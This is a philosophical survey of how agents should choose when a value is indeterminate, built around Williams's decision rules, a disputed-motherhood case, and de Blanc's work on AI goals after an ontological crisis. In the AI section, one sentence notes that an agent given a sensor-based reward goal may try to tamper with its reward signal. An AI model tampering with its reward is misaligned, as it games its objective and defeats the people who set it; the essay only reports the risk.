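Randomize does better as a description of how people talk about borderline cases. Suppose a speaker follows it, and gains 1 by saying something true and loses 1 by saying something false. When asked whether a borderline patch is red, she will say yes with a chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is red. When asked whether the boundary of "red" lies between two neighbouring patches, she will almost always say no, since very few sharpenings put it there. She will do this for every pair in the row, although on each sharpening the answer is yes for one pair. Many people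 talk this way, but it doesn't follow that they should choose this way when a child's home is at stake.

### Treating the gap as ordinary uncertainty

If epistemicists are right, there is a fact about whether Alpha is Omega, so he doesn't need a special rule. If he is half confident that he is Omega, he should average the two columns and invest.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams points out that epistemicists face a further choice. He distinguishes factual uncertainty from normative uncertainty. Someone is factually uncertain if she doesn't know whether pressing a button will give everyone a headache or put good food on the table. She is normatively uncertain if she knows that pressing it will put her friend into a perfect simulated life, but not how good such a life is. Williams thinks people should average over factual uncertainty, but not over uncertainty about what is valuable.

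Suppose a moral rule gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. One act would lead to a borderline case of that feature, and you are half confident that the feature is present. Another act has an expected value of 0.8.

- If your uncertainty is factual, the borderline outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so you should choose the act worth 0.8.
- If your uncertainty is normative, the borderline outcome is worth either 1 or 0. You should bring it about if it is worth 1 and avoid it if it is worth 0, but you can't tell which.

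So epistemicism gives usable advice only if the uncertainty is factual. Williams leans towards thinking it is, because you know the moral rule word for word and are unsure only how to apply it. He concedes you could argue the other way, since you also know everything about the outcome except its value, and he finds neither argument compelling. Edith could be unsure which woman is the mother or unsure what she values. Her sentence "Children should stay with their mother" suggests the first, but she may have no better test than the wording.

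Another theory might support treating moral indeterminacy as uncertainty without hidden boundaries in language. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron applied to the future a view on which the world itself can be unsettled and people may still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. For instance, people may be unsure whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, even if nothing yet settles the matter. Williams thinks this view is a more promising basis for the treatment because it doesn't make the meaning of "permissible" depend on small changes in usage. But people can find out about the trains by waiting until tomorrow. No later event will show whether Ada or Beth had been the mother, so it is less clear what Edith would be uncertain about.

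### Gaps, gluts and degrees of truth

Alpha could instead give up the assumption that every claim is either true or false and not both. Williams surveys three ways of doing so. Gap theorists think an indeterminate claim is neither true nor false, glut theorists think it is both, and degree theorists think it is partly true.

He explains the practical difference with a bower bird that values blue objects and nothing else. Suppose there are already ten. By pecking to the right, the bird can add one object that is clearly blue, and by pecking to the left it can add two that are borderline. Now take the rule that an outcome is worth the number of objects *of which it is true* that they are blue. In classical logic this is the same as counting the blue objects, but here the two rules come apart:

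| Theory | Value of pecking right | Value of pecking left | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 11 | 10 | right |
| Gluts | 11 | 12 | left |
| Degrees, each object blue to degree 0.6 | 11 | 11.2 | left |
| Degrees, each object blue to degree 0.4 | 11 | 10.8 | right |

For degrees, the table shows the sum of the objects' degrees of blueness. The bird now has a determinate answer on every theory, even though its value uses a vague word.

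To take this way out, a gap theorist has to give up the general principle that a claim is true if and only if things are as it says. If the principle held for borderline claims, then from the premise that such a claim isn't true, one could infer that things are not as it says. Since its denial isn't true either, one could also infer that things are not as the denial says, which contradicts the first conclusion. Counting only what is true also won't remove every indeterminacy. A person may know what each option is worth in its own terms and still face an indeterminate question about what she ought to do.

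When it is indeterminate what one may do, gap theorists hold that, for each act, it is neither true that one may do it nor true that one may not. To give usable advice, they can allow any act that isn't truly forbidden. Glut theorists hold that each act is both permitted and forbidden, and can allow any act that is truly permitted. Both policies therefore allow every borderline act, which seems too generous. Suppose you have promised the bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Surely you should bring the spoon, but both policies also allow the fork. If the theorists instead forbid every borderline act, they go wrong when the choice is between the fork and a red knife, because they forbid both.

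Degree theorists can say that you should do whatever is permissible to the highest degree, which favours the spoon over the fork and the fork over the knife. Williams rates their theory the best of the three, though he notes that a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty leads to bad choices. Suppose a doctor has one drug that will relieve a patient's illness and two others, one of which will cure him and the other kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She knows the first drug isn't the best of the three, so choosing the drug most likely to be the best would mean risking his life.

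Caprice also allows the fork. On the sharpening where the fork is blue, bringing it keeps the promise as well as bringing the spoon does, so it ties for best. Williams answers that an act can be blameless without being the one a good agent would choose. Anyone who condemns you for bringing the fork must take a side on whether it is blue, but bringing the spoon is the only reliable way to keep your promise. Edith can use the same reasoning if Ada and Beth share a house. Placing the child there determinately leaves it with its mother, and she has no good reason to send it to either woman alone.

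### Values without an exchange rate

Some choices seem unsettled even though the agent's concepts are precise. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, takes an example from Miriam Schoenfield. You can give a bag of goods to an arts charity or to a charity for homeless people. You may know how much each gift would achieve but not how to compare extra art with less suffering.

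The economist and philosopher John Broome treats such cases as vagueness. On his view, there is no fact about exactly how much art is worth one night less on the street. Williams defends this with a simple model. If *A* is the weight given to art, the value of an act is

*A* × (its value for art) + (1 − *A*) × (its value in relieving suffering)

Some weights are clearly wrong, such as 0 and 1, but every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 might be admissible. Suppose the first gift is worth 20 units to the arts and the second is worth 25 units in relieving suffering. Each weight is then a sharpening:

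| Weight on art | Arts charity | Homeless charity | Arts charity with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 13 |

The model explains why a small improvement breaks a tie but may not settle a hard choice. If two credit cards are equally good for making a donation, and one of them adds half a per cent to the gift, you should use that one. But a bonus of 1 for the arts charity doesn't settle the choice between the charities, because the homeless charity still comes out ahead when art has a weight of 0.4. It would take a bonus of more than 7 to change that.

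On Caprice, you may still give to either charity after the bonus is added. On Randomize, the bonus changes the odds. It lowers the value of *A* at which the options are equal from 5/9 to 8/15, so if all the admissible weights count equally, the chance of giving to the arts charity rises from 2/9 to 1/3.

The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees with Broome. She thinks two options can be "on a par", or comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She argues that hard choices feel different from borderline cases. If Jack has to sort people into two groups, bald and not bald, he can put Herbert, a borderline case, in either group and think no more about it. But someone who has chosen between conflicting values may keep wondering whether she chose correctly.

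Williams replies that Jack isn't troubled because nothing important depends on whether Herbert is bald. In one of Williams's own examples, Alpha will receive some luxuries and must decide who will do forced labour in return. He can choose Omega or an unrelated person called Beta, but Omega would have to work much longer and harder. If Alpha is Omega, he should do the work for his own luxuries. If he is not, Beta should do it, because that involves less suffering. Alpha could reasonably keep worrying about this choice even though he knows that it is indeterminate which option is right.

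Williams also explains why the worry would last. By choosing Omega, Alpha commits himself to judging that he is Omega. Someone in the same position who chose Beta would commit himself to the opposite, and Alpha would have to think him mistaken. But both decided in the same way on the same evidence, so Alpha must think his own way of deciding is unreliable.

Alpha's example is a good reply to the claim that people never worry about borderline cases, but it is weaker as evidence that hard choices *are* borderline cases. The example concerns survival, and people find it hard to believe that a question about survival has no answer. Alpha may still be worrying because he suspects that there was a fact about who would do the work, and that he got it wrong.

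### Taking the sugar

Caspar Hare's 2010 paper *Take the Sugar* raises a harder question about small improvements. Suppose neither of two objects is better than the other, and adding a dollar to one wouldn't settle the choice between them. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which object goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. Hare argues that you should take the left-hand box, because it gives you the same chance of each object as the right-hand box does, plus a dollar.

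We can test this on the charities. Suppose a gift to the arts charity and a gift to the homeless charity are in two sealed envelopes, a coin toss decided which went in which, and the left-hand envelope carries a bonus of 1. If art has a weight of 0.4, the left-hand envelope has an expected value of (8 + 15)/2 + 1 = 12.5, and the other has 11.5. If art has a weight of 0.6, the figures are 12 and 11. The left-hand envelope is better on every admissible weight, so under Caprice you must take it.

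Schoenfield objects to this result. You know that one envelope holds the arts gift and the other the homeless gift, with a bonus added to one of them. If you opened the envelopes, you could take either, because the bonus would not make one gift better than the other, whichever gift it was with. She thinks you can't be required to prefer an envelope when you are certain that its contents are not better. Models that represent values by a set of functions violate this principle whenever they make an act compulsory because every function in the set favours it.

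Williams accepts that the objection applies to his own model, so he has to deny that you are free to choose in such a case. Hare's argument partly supports him, because while the envelopes are sealed, you have no reason to prefer the one without the bonus. But the requirement to take the left-hand envelope disappears as soon as you look inside, whatever you find there. Anyone who defends a set of utility functions has to explain why you should follow a requirement when you know it would disappear if you had better information.

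### How the rules apply to Edith

Suppose Edith gives a value of 1 to the child living with its mother all the time, and 0 to its living apart from her. She could also have the child spend half of each week with Ada and half with Beth. She gives 0.6 to its spending half the week with its mother, because a child who sees its mother every few days keeps most of what matters to her. If the only sharpenings are the genetic and the gestational one, the options compare as follows:

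| Option | Ada is the mother | Beth is the mother | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's home | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Beth's home | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the week with each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An institution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules and theories give her this advice:

| Rule or theory | What Edith should do |
|---|---|
| Averaging | divide the week |
| Worst case | divide the week |
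| Levi's two-stage rule | choose either woman, since dividing the week drops out at the first stage |
| Caprice | choose either woman, but not divide the week |
| Randomize | choose a woman at random, with a chance of 1/2 for each |
| Epistemicism, factual uncertainty | divide the week, if she is half confident in each woman's claim |
| Epistemicism, normative uncertainty | choose whichever woman is the mother, though she can't know which |
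| Gaps, counting only what is true | treat all four options alike |
| Gluts, counting whatever is true | choose any option except the institution |
| Degrees of truth | divide the week, if each woman is the mother to degree 0.5 |

The gap theorist's result is the hardest to accept. If it isn't true of either woman that she is the mother, then no option truly leaves the child with its mother, and Edith's value gives her no reason to keep the child out of the institution. A gap theorist could restore the reason by objecting to the institution because it *truly* separates the child from its mother, but Edith's value would then need two clauses instead of one.

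The other rules disagree mainly about compromise. Williams gives a similar example about a patient on the borderline between life and death. An expensive treatment is best if he is alive, and no treatment is best if he is dead, because the money could help someone else. A cheap, mediocre treatment is not best on either sharpening. If the doctors were merely unsure whether he was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge, but on Williams's account it is forbidden when it is indeterminate whether he is alive.

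One argument for this ban is that Edith can be certain that dividing the week isn't the best option by the standard of her value, because the child would be better off living all the time with whichever woman is the mother. A doctor who gives her patient the safe drug also knows that a better one exists, but she has a reason to hedge, because he might die. Edith, by contrast, will never discover that she chose the wrong woman, since no fact makes either choice wrong. One argument against the ban is that choosing Beth wholly frustrates Edith's value on the genetic sharpening. If she finds that as bad as a real risk of failure, she has a reason to average across the sharpenings, but she would need to weight them, and her past use of "mother" may not determine the weights.

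Small advantages also matter more under some rules than others. Suppose Edith can't divide the week, and Ada lives slightly nearer to a good school, which adds 0.05 to the value of Ada's home. Under averaging, Ada's home now scores 0.55 and Beth's 0.5, so the small difference in distance decides where the child grows up. Under Caprice, Edith may still choose Beth, because Beth's home scores 1 to Ada's 0.05 on the gestational sharpening.

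Edith probably cares about more than one thing, and this can reverse the advice against compromise. If the child loves both women, and Edith gives a value of 0.5 to its seeing both of them every week, then dividing the week between their homes is worth 1.1 on each sharpening. This is better than choosing either Ada's home or Beth's home, whichever woman is the mother, so Caprice requires Edith to divide the week.

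## Keeping later choices consistent with earlier ones

If Edith can't divide the child's week, Caprice allows her to choose Ada today and, by itself, would allow her to choose Beth next week. Suppose Edith pays a builder to convert a room in Ada's house and then, before the child moves in, decides to send the child to Beth. The child ends up where it would have been if Edith had chosen Beth at once, but Edith has wasted the money. This is worse than choosing Beth at once, whichever woman is the mother, although Edith's value allowed each decision when she made it.

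### The buyback offer

Williams raises the problem with the case of Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet. It is indeterminate whether he will be Omega. Suppose Alpha has made the investment that will enrich Omega. Before he enters, the broker returns and offers him half his money back if he cancels the contract. That would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5 instead of 10.

| Course of action | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
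|---|---|---|
| Reject the investment | +10 | −90 |
| Invest, then refuse the buyback | +100 | −100 |
| Invest, then accept the buyback | +5 | −95 |

Caprice allows Alpha to invest, because investing is best if he is Omega. Once he has invested, it also allows him to accept the buyback, because −95 is better than −100 if he is not Omega. But if he does both, he ends up 5 worse off, on both sharpenings, than if he had rejected the investment. If he follows Randomize, choosing afresh with even odds each time, he will do both in a quarter of cases.

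Two acts can each be permissible even if doing both is not. In Williams's example, a person may date either of two people but usually not both at once. The buyback is more awkward for Caprice, which allows the second step even when Alpha takes into account that he has already invested.

Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) had raised a similar puzzle about ordinary uncertainty. Someone offers you two bets on rain, one after the other, and tells you about both in advance. On the first, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. On the second, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so it makes no sense to refuse both. But suppose your evidence shows only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 80%. The first bet is bad if the chance is above 60%, and the second is bad if it is below 40%, so a permissive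 rule like Caprice lets you refuse each in turn. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise degrees of belief.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that handles the two bets, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. Even if Elga is right about rain, Edith would find his conclusion hard to apply. She could settle on a precise degree of belief about the weather, but being more rational won't make her 1950 concept of a mother more precise.

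### Whole plans and a running record

One repair is to judge whole courses of action, as Brian Weatherson's own version of Caprice does. It allows a sequence of acts if and only if the sequence is best on at least one sharpening. Rejecting the investment is best if Alpha is not Omega, and investing and then refusing the buyback is best if he is. Investing and then accepting the buyback is best on neither sharpening, so the rule forbids it. Randomize needs a similar change, such as by having Alpha pick a sharpening at random at the beginning and then stick to it.

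People don't know which choices they will face, so a plan that guaranteed consistency would have to cover every situation that might arise. Williams says he can no more commit himself to such a "hyperplan" than he can hit a bullseye from twenty metres. An adviser also can't work out the best hyperplan and pass on only its first step, because investing is the first step of both the best course on one sharpening and the course that loses on both sharpenings.

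Williams therefore proposes a running record, which he adapts from Stewart Shapiro's work on how speakers use vague words in conversation. It works as follows:

1. Begin with every sharpening on the record.
2. Choose an act that is best on at least one sharpening still there.
3. Afterwards, remove every sharpening on which that act was impermissible.
4. Use the shorter record for the next choice.

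When Alpha invests, he rules out the sharpening on which he is not Omega. He must then refuse the buyback, because it looks good only on that sharpening.

For Randomize, the record changes the odds as well. Williams illustrates this with two successive choices, whether to do A and then whether to do B, where doing both is a sure loss. To give the choices some content, let A be Edith's naming Ada as the mother and B her naming Beth. Naming both would be a mistake on every sharpening that allows only one mother, and naming neither is right if the mother is Clara, who is rearing the child. The shares of sharpenings are:

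| | Names Beth (B) | Does not name Beth (not-B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Names Ada (A)** | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Does not name Ada (not-A)** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

At the first choice, Edith names Ada with a chance of 0.3. If she does, only sharpenings that favour Ada remain, and the chance of her naming Beth falls to 0. If she doesn't, the sharpenings that favour Ada go, leaving 0.7 of the original set. Beth's share of what remains is 0.2/0.7 = 2/7, so Edith names her with that chance. Before either choice, the chance that she will name Beth is

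0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2

which matches the share of sharpenings that favoured Beth to begin with. (Williams's text gives an overall chance of 0.5, which must be a slip.) The match holds in general, because removing sharpenings works like conditional probability. By choosing one step at a time, Edith gets the same odds as if she had drawn a sharpening at random before she began.

The record also leads to a prediction about how people talk. Suppose someone asks you about 99 borderline patches of colour in turn, starting from the reddest, and there are 100 equally weighted places where "red" might stop applying. The chance that you call the first patch red is 99/100. You have only a 1 in 10 chance of calling the first 90 patches red, but if you do, only 10 possible boundaries remain, and the chance that you call the 91st red is 9/10, although it looks distinctly orange. If the questions start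 from the orange end, your earlier answers make you likely to keep saying "not red". This is a small example of the path dependence that Wilson found in language.

Williams thinks this captures the pressure people feel to go on saying "red", though he suspects that the predicted chances are too high near the end. He also mentions that after people switch to "not red", they tend to relabel the last few patches they called "red" as not red too, if asked again. This fits badly, because the purpose of his record is to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones, so someone keeping it would have to stand by her earlier answers.

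### An offer to wait

In comments on a draft of the paper, Elga found a case where the record gives the wrong result. Alpha can invest now, reject now, or take a bonus worth 1 and choose between investing and rejecting in five minutes. If he waits, he keeps both options and gets the bonus, so he should obviously wait. But Alpha knows that he will choose at random later, with even odds, so waiting has the same expected utilities as the coin toss with a bonus. Like the coin toss, waiting is best on neither sharpening, so it is not permitted under the record.

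If Alpha judges whole courses of action instead, he gets the opposite answer. Waiting and then investing is worth 101 if he is Omega, and waiting and then rejecting is worth −89 if he is not. Each is the best course on its sharpening, and both begin with waiting. The step-by-step rule was supposed to produce a permissible course, but here it forbids waiting, which is the only way to start one. Williams accepts that he has to change something.

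Alpha could decide now what he will do in five minutes, which would make "wait and then invest" one of his present options. That works here, but in another case waiting might bring a better offer only if some unlikely event occurs, such as a special vote at the United Nations, and nobody plans for every such event. Williams ends up with two more general interpretations of the record.

**Steady uncertainty with bookkeeping.** Each sharpening comes with a complete hyperplan. Alpha keeps track of which hyperplans his acts have fitted so far, and his next act only has to fit one of them. All the hyperplans begin with waiting, so he waits. He never forms a belief about whether he is Omega. The drawback, as Williams admits, is that this no longer explains Alpha's choice in the ordinary way, by his beliefs, desires and options at the time.

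**Making up one's mind.** On the other interpretation, by acting Alpha really does come to believe that he is Omega, or that he is not. The reasoning runs:

1. It is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, so it is also indeterminate what rationality requires him to do.
2. Alpha assumes that he will act rationally.
3. On the sharpening where he is Omega, rationality requires investing, so he is certain that he will invest later. Waiting is then worth 101.
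4. On the other sharpening, he is certain that he will reject, and waiting is worth −89. So waiting is best on both.
5. Once he has invested, the second sharpening implies that he acted irrationally. To go on believing that he is rational, he has to give it up.

Williams calls the resulting judgement groundless and arbitrary. He claims only that a critic of Alpha's choice would have to take a side, as with the greenish-blue fork. He compares the choice to an act that the law doesn't punish, whether or not it is legal. He is attracted to this interpretation but doesn't want his theory to depend on it.

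On either interpretation, Alpha can lose money by tossing a coin instead of choosing at random. If he invested because of a coin toss, both sharpenings stay on the record, so he may then accept the buyback and lose 5 for certain.

### Belief without new evidence

Elga's 2010 paper had already criticised both ideas as applied to ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you don't know whether it will rain, and could reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket. If acting narrowed your beliefs, putting on the poncho would make you confident of rain, even though your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

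The objection is weaker for Alpha. It can be rational to wear a poncho on a day that turns out dry, so you can infer little about the rain from learning that you chose rationally. But on Williams's second interpretation, what is rational for Alpha depends on whether he is Omega, because he already knows all the physical facts. If he learns that he invested, and assumes that he acted rationally, it follows that he is Omega. However, that assumption is doubtful, because he knows he chose at random and would have drawn the opposite conclusion just as validly if he had happened to reject.

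Bookkeeping avoids the poncho objection because Alpha's beliefs stay the same. But Elga has a second argument, about a woman named Sally who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused the first bet on rain and is now considering the second. In the other, she is considering the second bet without having been offered the first. Her beliefs about rain and the amounts she could win or lose on the second bet are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take that bet in one and not in the other. He thinks this holds even if she had planned to take it, provided she doesn't mind breaking plans, because he finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

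A similar argument applies to the buyback. Suppose that in one version of the story Alpha made the investment himself, and in another a clerk made it for him by mistake. In both versions, he gets +100 or −100 if he refuses the buyback and +5 or −95 if he accepts. Yet the record rules out accepting in the first version but not in the second. Alpha cares only about what happens to him, so it is hard to see why it should matter who made the investment.

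### Rationality one moment at a time

In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) defends the general view behind this complaint, that rationality has no essentially diachronic norms. A diachronic norm connects what a person thinks or does at one time with what she thinks or does at another. The word "essentially" allows the past to matter through what remains of it now. Edith's memory of a promise to Ada is part of her present state of mind, and a converted room is part of her present situation. But under the running record, Alpha must refuse the buyback just because of what he did earlier.

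Moss objects to Williams's theory and proposes time-slice theories of action under indeterminacy in its place. She supports them with an analogy from ethics, saying that we should understand someone torn between two interpretations of her situation as we understand someone torn between values that have no common measure. As Lennertz (2022) describes Moss's approach to imprecise beliefs, a person decides according to the precise degree of belief she identifies with, and her imprecise state of mind doesn't determine which one that is.

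The corresponding theory would let Edith act on whichever sharpening she identifies with now. Suppose a cellist torn between music and medicine turns down a place at medical school, then changes her mind a year later and accepts a worse one. Either choice would have gone better if she had made it at the start and kept to it. Her friends may regret the lost year, but they needn't think either decision irrational. If Edith's case is similar, she may identify with the genetic sharpening when she converts the room and with the gestational one when she sends the child to Beth.

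This analogy challenges Williams's view because he treats conflicts between values as a kind of indeterminacy. If the cellist may change her mind, he needs a reason why Alpha may not. He could insist that the cellist should have stuck to her first choice, but that seems too strict on people who are torn.

The Cabinet gives time-slice theorists another argument. Suppose the broker makes the buyback offer to Omega instead, after he leaves the machine. If the record binds only the person who made the earlier choice, it is indeterminate whether the record binds Omega. If only Omega's present situation matters, we can decide whether an old choice constrains him without first settling whether he is Alpha.

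The time-slice view has a drawback too, because a broker could take money from Alpha every time Alpha changed his mind. Foresight gives Alpha only limited protection. If he thinks there is an even chance that he will later accept the buyback, investing is worth 52.5 if he is Omega, which still beats rejecting (10). Caprice would rule out investing only if he were about 95% sure that he would sell back. If the broker allows it, he could also sign something that prevents him from cancelling. Edith could likewise make an agreement with Ada that carries a penalty for breaking it, which would give her a reason to keep her choice when she was tempted to abandon it.

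### What an arbitrary choice adds to a value

Suppose Edith chooses Ada at random, acting on the genetic sharpening, and the child moves in. Her choice might have added any of three things to her old value:

- *A new part of the value.* She now wants children to be with the woman who supplied the egg.
- *A commitment.* She will treat that woman as the mother, but she may go back on this.
- *A record.* She knows which sharpening she acted on, and her value is as indeterminate as before.

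Making up one's mind leads most naturally to the first, although strictly Alpha acquires a belief, not a new desire. Moss's approach fits a commitment that Edith may revoke, and bookkeeping fits a record. The differences appear when Edith later learns something.

| What Edith learns | New part of the value | Commitment | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth supplied the egg as well | Beth | Beth | Beth |
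| In 1950, Edith already counted the woman who gives birth | Ada | Beth, unless there is enough reason to keep the commitment | Beth |
| A second child has the same kind of divided parentage | the woman who supplied the egg | either woman, if the commitment concerned only the first child | the woman who supplied the egg, if both choices belong to one course of action |

In the first row, a blood test shows that the clinic mixed up its samples. Edith had settled on a rule about eggs, and that rule now favours Beth. But if Edith remembers only that she decided "Ada is the mother", she may think she has to stand by Ada. She needs to remember which sharpening she acted on as well as which woman she chose.

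The second row is the hardest test. Suppose Edith finds a diary from 1950 in which she discussed a magazine story about a woman who carries another woman's child. She wrote that the woman who gave birth was plainly the mother and should keep the child. Suppose the diary entry is good enough evidence that her value had an answer all along and that she had forgotten it.

If wanting children to be with the woman who supplied the egg has become part of what Edith values, the diary only describes what she used to value and gives her no reason to move the child. In that case, she has replaced her old value through a random choice, even though the old value settled the question.

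She also has a problem if she made up her mind and kept only the resulting belief. She would then assign the gestational sharpening a probability of zero, and ordinary updating on evidence never raises a probability from zero. To take the diary seriously, she has to remember that she reached her belief by an arbitrary choice, not by learning something.

If she has kept a record, she still has the original set of sharpenings. The diary rules out the genetic sharpening, the only one left on the record, so the record can no longer guide her. But she can go back to the original set, cross out the genetic sharpening and act on the gestational one. This is in the spirit of Williams's account, since he values the record only as a means to a course of action that is permissible overall, and a course based on a sharpening that was never admissible is not.

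As a commitment, the choice has only as much force as Edith's present reasons give it. Ada may have left her job to look after the child, and the child may have grown attached to her. Those are reasons to leave the child with Ada even after Edith reads the diary, but they concern Ada's sacrifice and the child's happiness. Edith can weigh them without pretending that her old value favoured Ada. She can still do so if she keeps a record, so keeping one doesn't oblige her to move the child regardless of the consequences.

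The third row shows that a record can constrain Edith more than a commitment does. Suppose she sends the first child to the woman who supplied the egg and the second to the woman who gave birth. Exactly one child is then with its mother on each sharpening, genetic or gestational. If she had followed one sharpening throughout, both children would have been with their mothers on that sharpening. The mixed choice, judged as a single course of action, is therefore best on neither, so Caprice forbids it. If she treats the children separately, the record starts again with the second child and she may choose either woman. Her belief that children should stay with their mother was about each child, which is some reason to treat them separately, but she also meant it as a general rule for all children.

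## Artificial agents whose goals are written in an outdated model

When Ada and Beth both ask for the child, Edith can think about what she wanted. A computer program that pursues a goal may not be able to. Its programmers have to state the goal in terms of some model of the world, and the program may later adopt a better model in which those terms no longer appear. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent with a classical model of physics that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. In a quantum model, atoms are not basic and may not appear, so the agent can't identify which states of its new model achieve its goal.

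Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, such as receiving a high reward signal, because a new model doesn't change what the sensors can read. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the outside world, and a reward signal only stands in for those changes. The agent may also try to tamper with the signal.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

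De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The utility function gives a value to every state of the old model. To value the states of the new model, he looks for a map φ that translates new states into old ones. The map can be uncertain, assigning each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. A new state is then worth the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

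value of new state *s* = Σ φ(*o* given *s*) × (value of old state *o*), summed over all old states *o*

A second map translates old states into new ones, and a computer searches for both maps together:

1. Start with random values for the two maps.
2. Use the old model to imitate the new one. Translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there, and translate the result back. Then use the new model to imitate the old one in the same way.
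3. Measure how far these imitations, and the sensor readings each model predicts with the help of the maps, differ from the model they imitate.
4. Adjust the maps a little at a time to reduce the total difference, until no small adjustment helps.

De Blanc measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one set of probabilities *Q* approximates another set *P*:

D(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*))

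The divergence is 0 if the two sets match exactly, and infinite if *Q* rules out something that *P* allows.

He tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. This was the best result from ten runs of the search:

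| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the new right end, the answer de Blanc thought most plausible. If its goal had instead been to stand in the second cell of the old corridor, the same map would give new cell 2 a value of 1 and new cell 3 a value of about 0.5. The procedure would in effect have averaged over two ways of matching the cells, and averaging is only one of the rival rules for choosing when a goal is indeterminate.

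### Two maps that fit equally well

The procedure can fail to give an answer. For example, suppose a self-driving car carries a child between two houses, and it can either wait or drive the child to the other house. The car's old model has two states: the child is with its mother, which is worth 1, or away from her, which is worth 0. The car's only sensor reports that the child is in a house with a woman, so it gives the same reading in both states.

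The programmers now install a new model. Its two states are that the child is with Ada, who supplied the egg, and that the child is with Beth, who gave birth. Waiting still leaves the state unchanged, and driving still switches it. Two maps fit perfectly:

| | First map | Second map | Half-and-half map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Ada" corresponds to | with its mother | away from its mother | either, with probability 1/2 |
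| "With Beth" corresponds to | away from its mother | with its mother | either, with probability 1/2 |
| Total divergence | 0 | 0 | 8 bits |
| Best act if the child is with Ada | wait | drive | no preference |

The half-and-half map is worse because it can't predict where the child will be after either action. A map that counts both women as the mother has an infinite divergence, because the old model allows the child to be away from its mother and this map never does.

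The first two maps both have a divergence of 0, the lowest possible, so a longer search can't choose between them. De Blanc also requires that a map depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Swapping the names "Ada" and "Beth" in the new model changes none of its predictions, so any score based on predictions must be the same for both maps. The computer will settle on whichever map is closer to its random starting values. Like Edwin with his aeroplane, the car will then act without any sign that it could have reached the opposite answer.

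More sensors might break the tie, but the result would depend on which sensors the manufacturer had installed. Suppose the car has a genetic test, and its old model predicted a match whenever the child was with its mother. The first map now fits better, so the car favours Ada. If the car had a reader for birth records instead, it would favour Beth. The divergence measures how well each model predicts what happens in the other, but it doesn't take into account why anyone wanted the child to be with its mother.

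De Blanc's procedure always returns a utility function, even when the choice between maps is arbitrary. He called it ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped others would improve on it. One of his suggestions was to give values to only some states of a single model and let the agent generalise to the rest.

### Rescuing the old value

Wei Dai argued in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people face the same problem. He imagined a robot that collects spare change and represents the world as everyday objects. When a prankster replaces its model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the objects it needs. People also think of the world as made up of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and of pain as something like a label attached to a person. They avoid the robot's failure by keeping this everyday model and consulting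 physics only when they need to, so they never have to decide which movements of particles are pain. Dai doubted that this would still work if people had many copies of themselves or merged their minds.

Dai hoped that one general method for moving between models might solve many ethical problems at once, but he took seriously the possibility that no acceptable method exists. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, and evolution may have put their everyday model together so haphazardly that no principled translation is available. A commenter replied that the problem seemed to have too many solutions, not too few. The car is such a case, since it has two perfect maps, but that doesn't help someone who refuses to choose between them arbitrarily. Dai didn't assume that there is a right answer, and he didn't propose what to do if there isn't one.

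Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which a commenter credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should by default feel the same way about what it consists of. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that real warmth doesn't exist, or go on valuing it as particle motion. Both attitudes are consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer either. The main argument for the default, addressed to people who are still undecided, is that ending up with no values at all would not be sensible.

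Heat is an easy case because the value can transfer to only one thing. Arbital also considers people who had treated the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as one valuable kind of warmth. After discovering that the two are different, they would by default value both, although the discovery might change how they feel about one. Edith can't simply transfer her value to both candidates, because the child can't live full-time with both women.

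Arbital also suggests asking what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the facts. Someone who had always known what heat is would probably still like warm summers. But if Edith had grown up knowing that one woman can supply the egg and another give birth, her view of which woman is the mother might have depended on whether she grew up in England or California.

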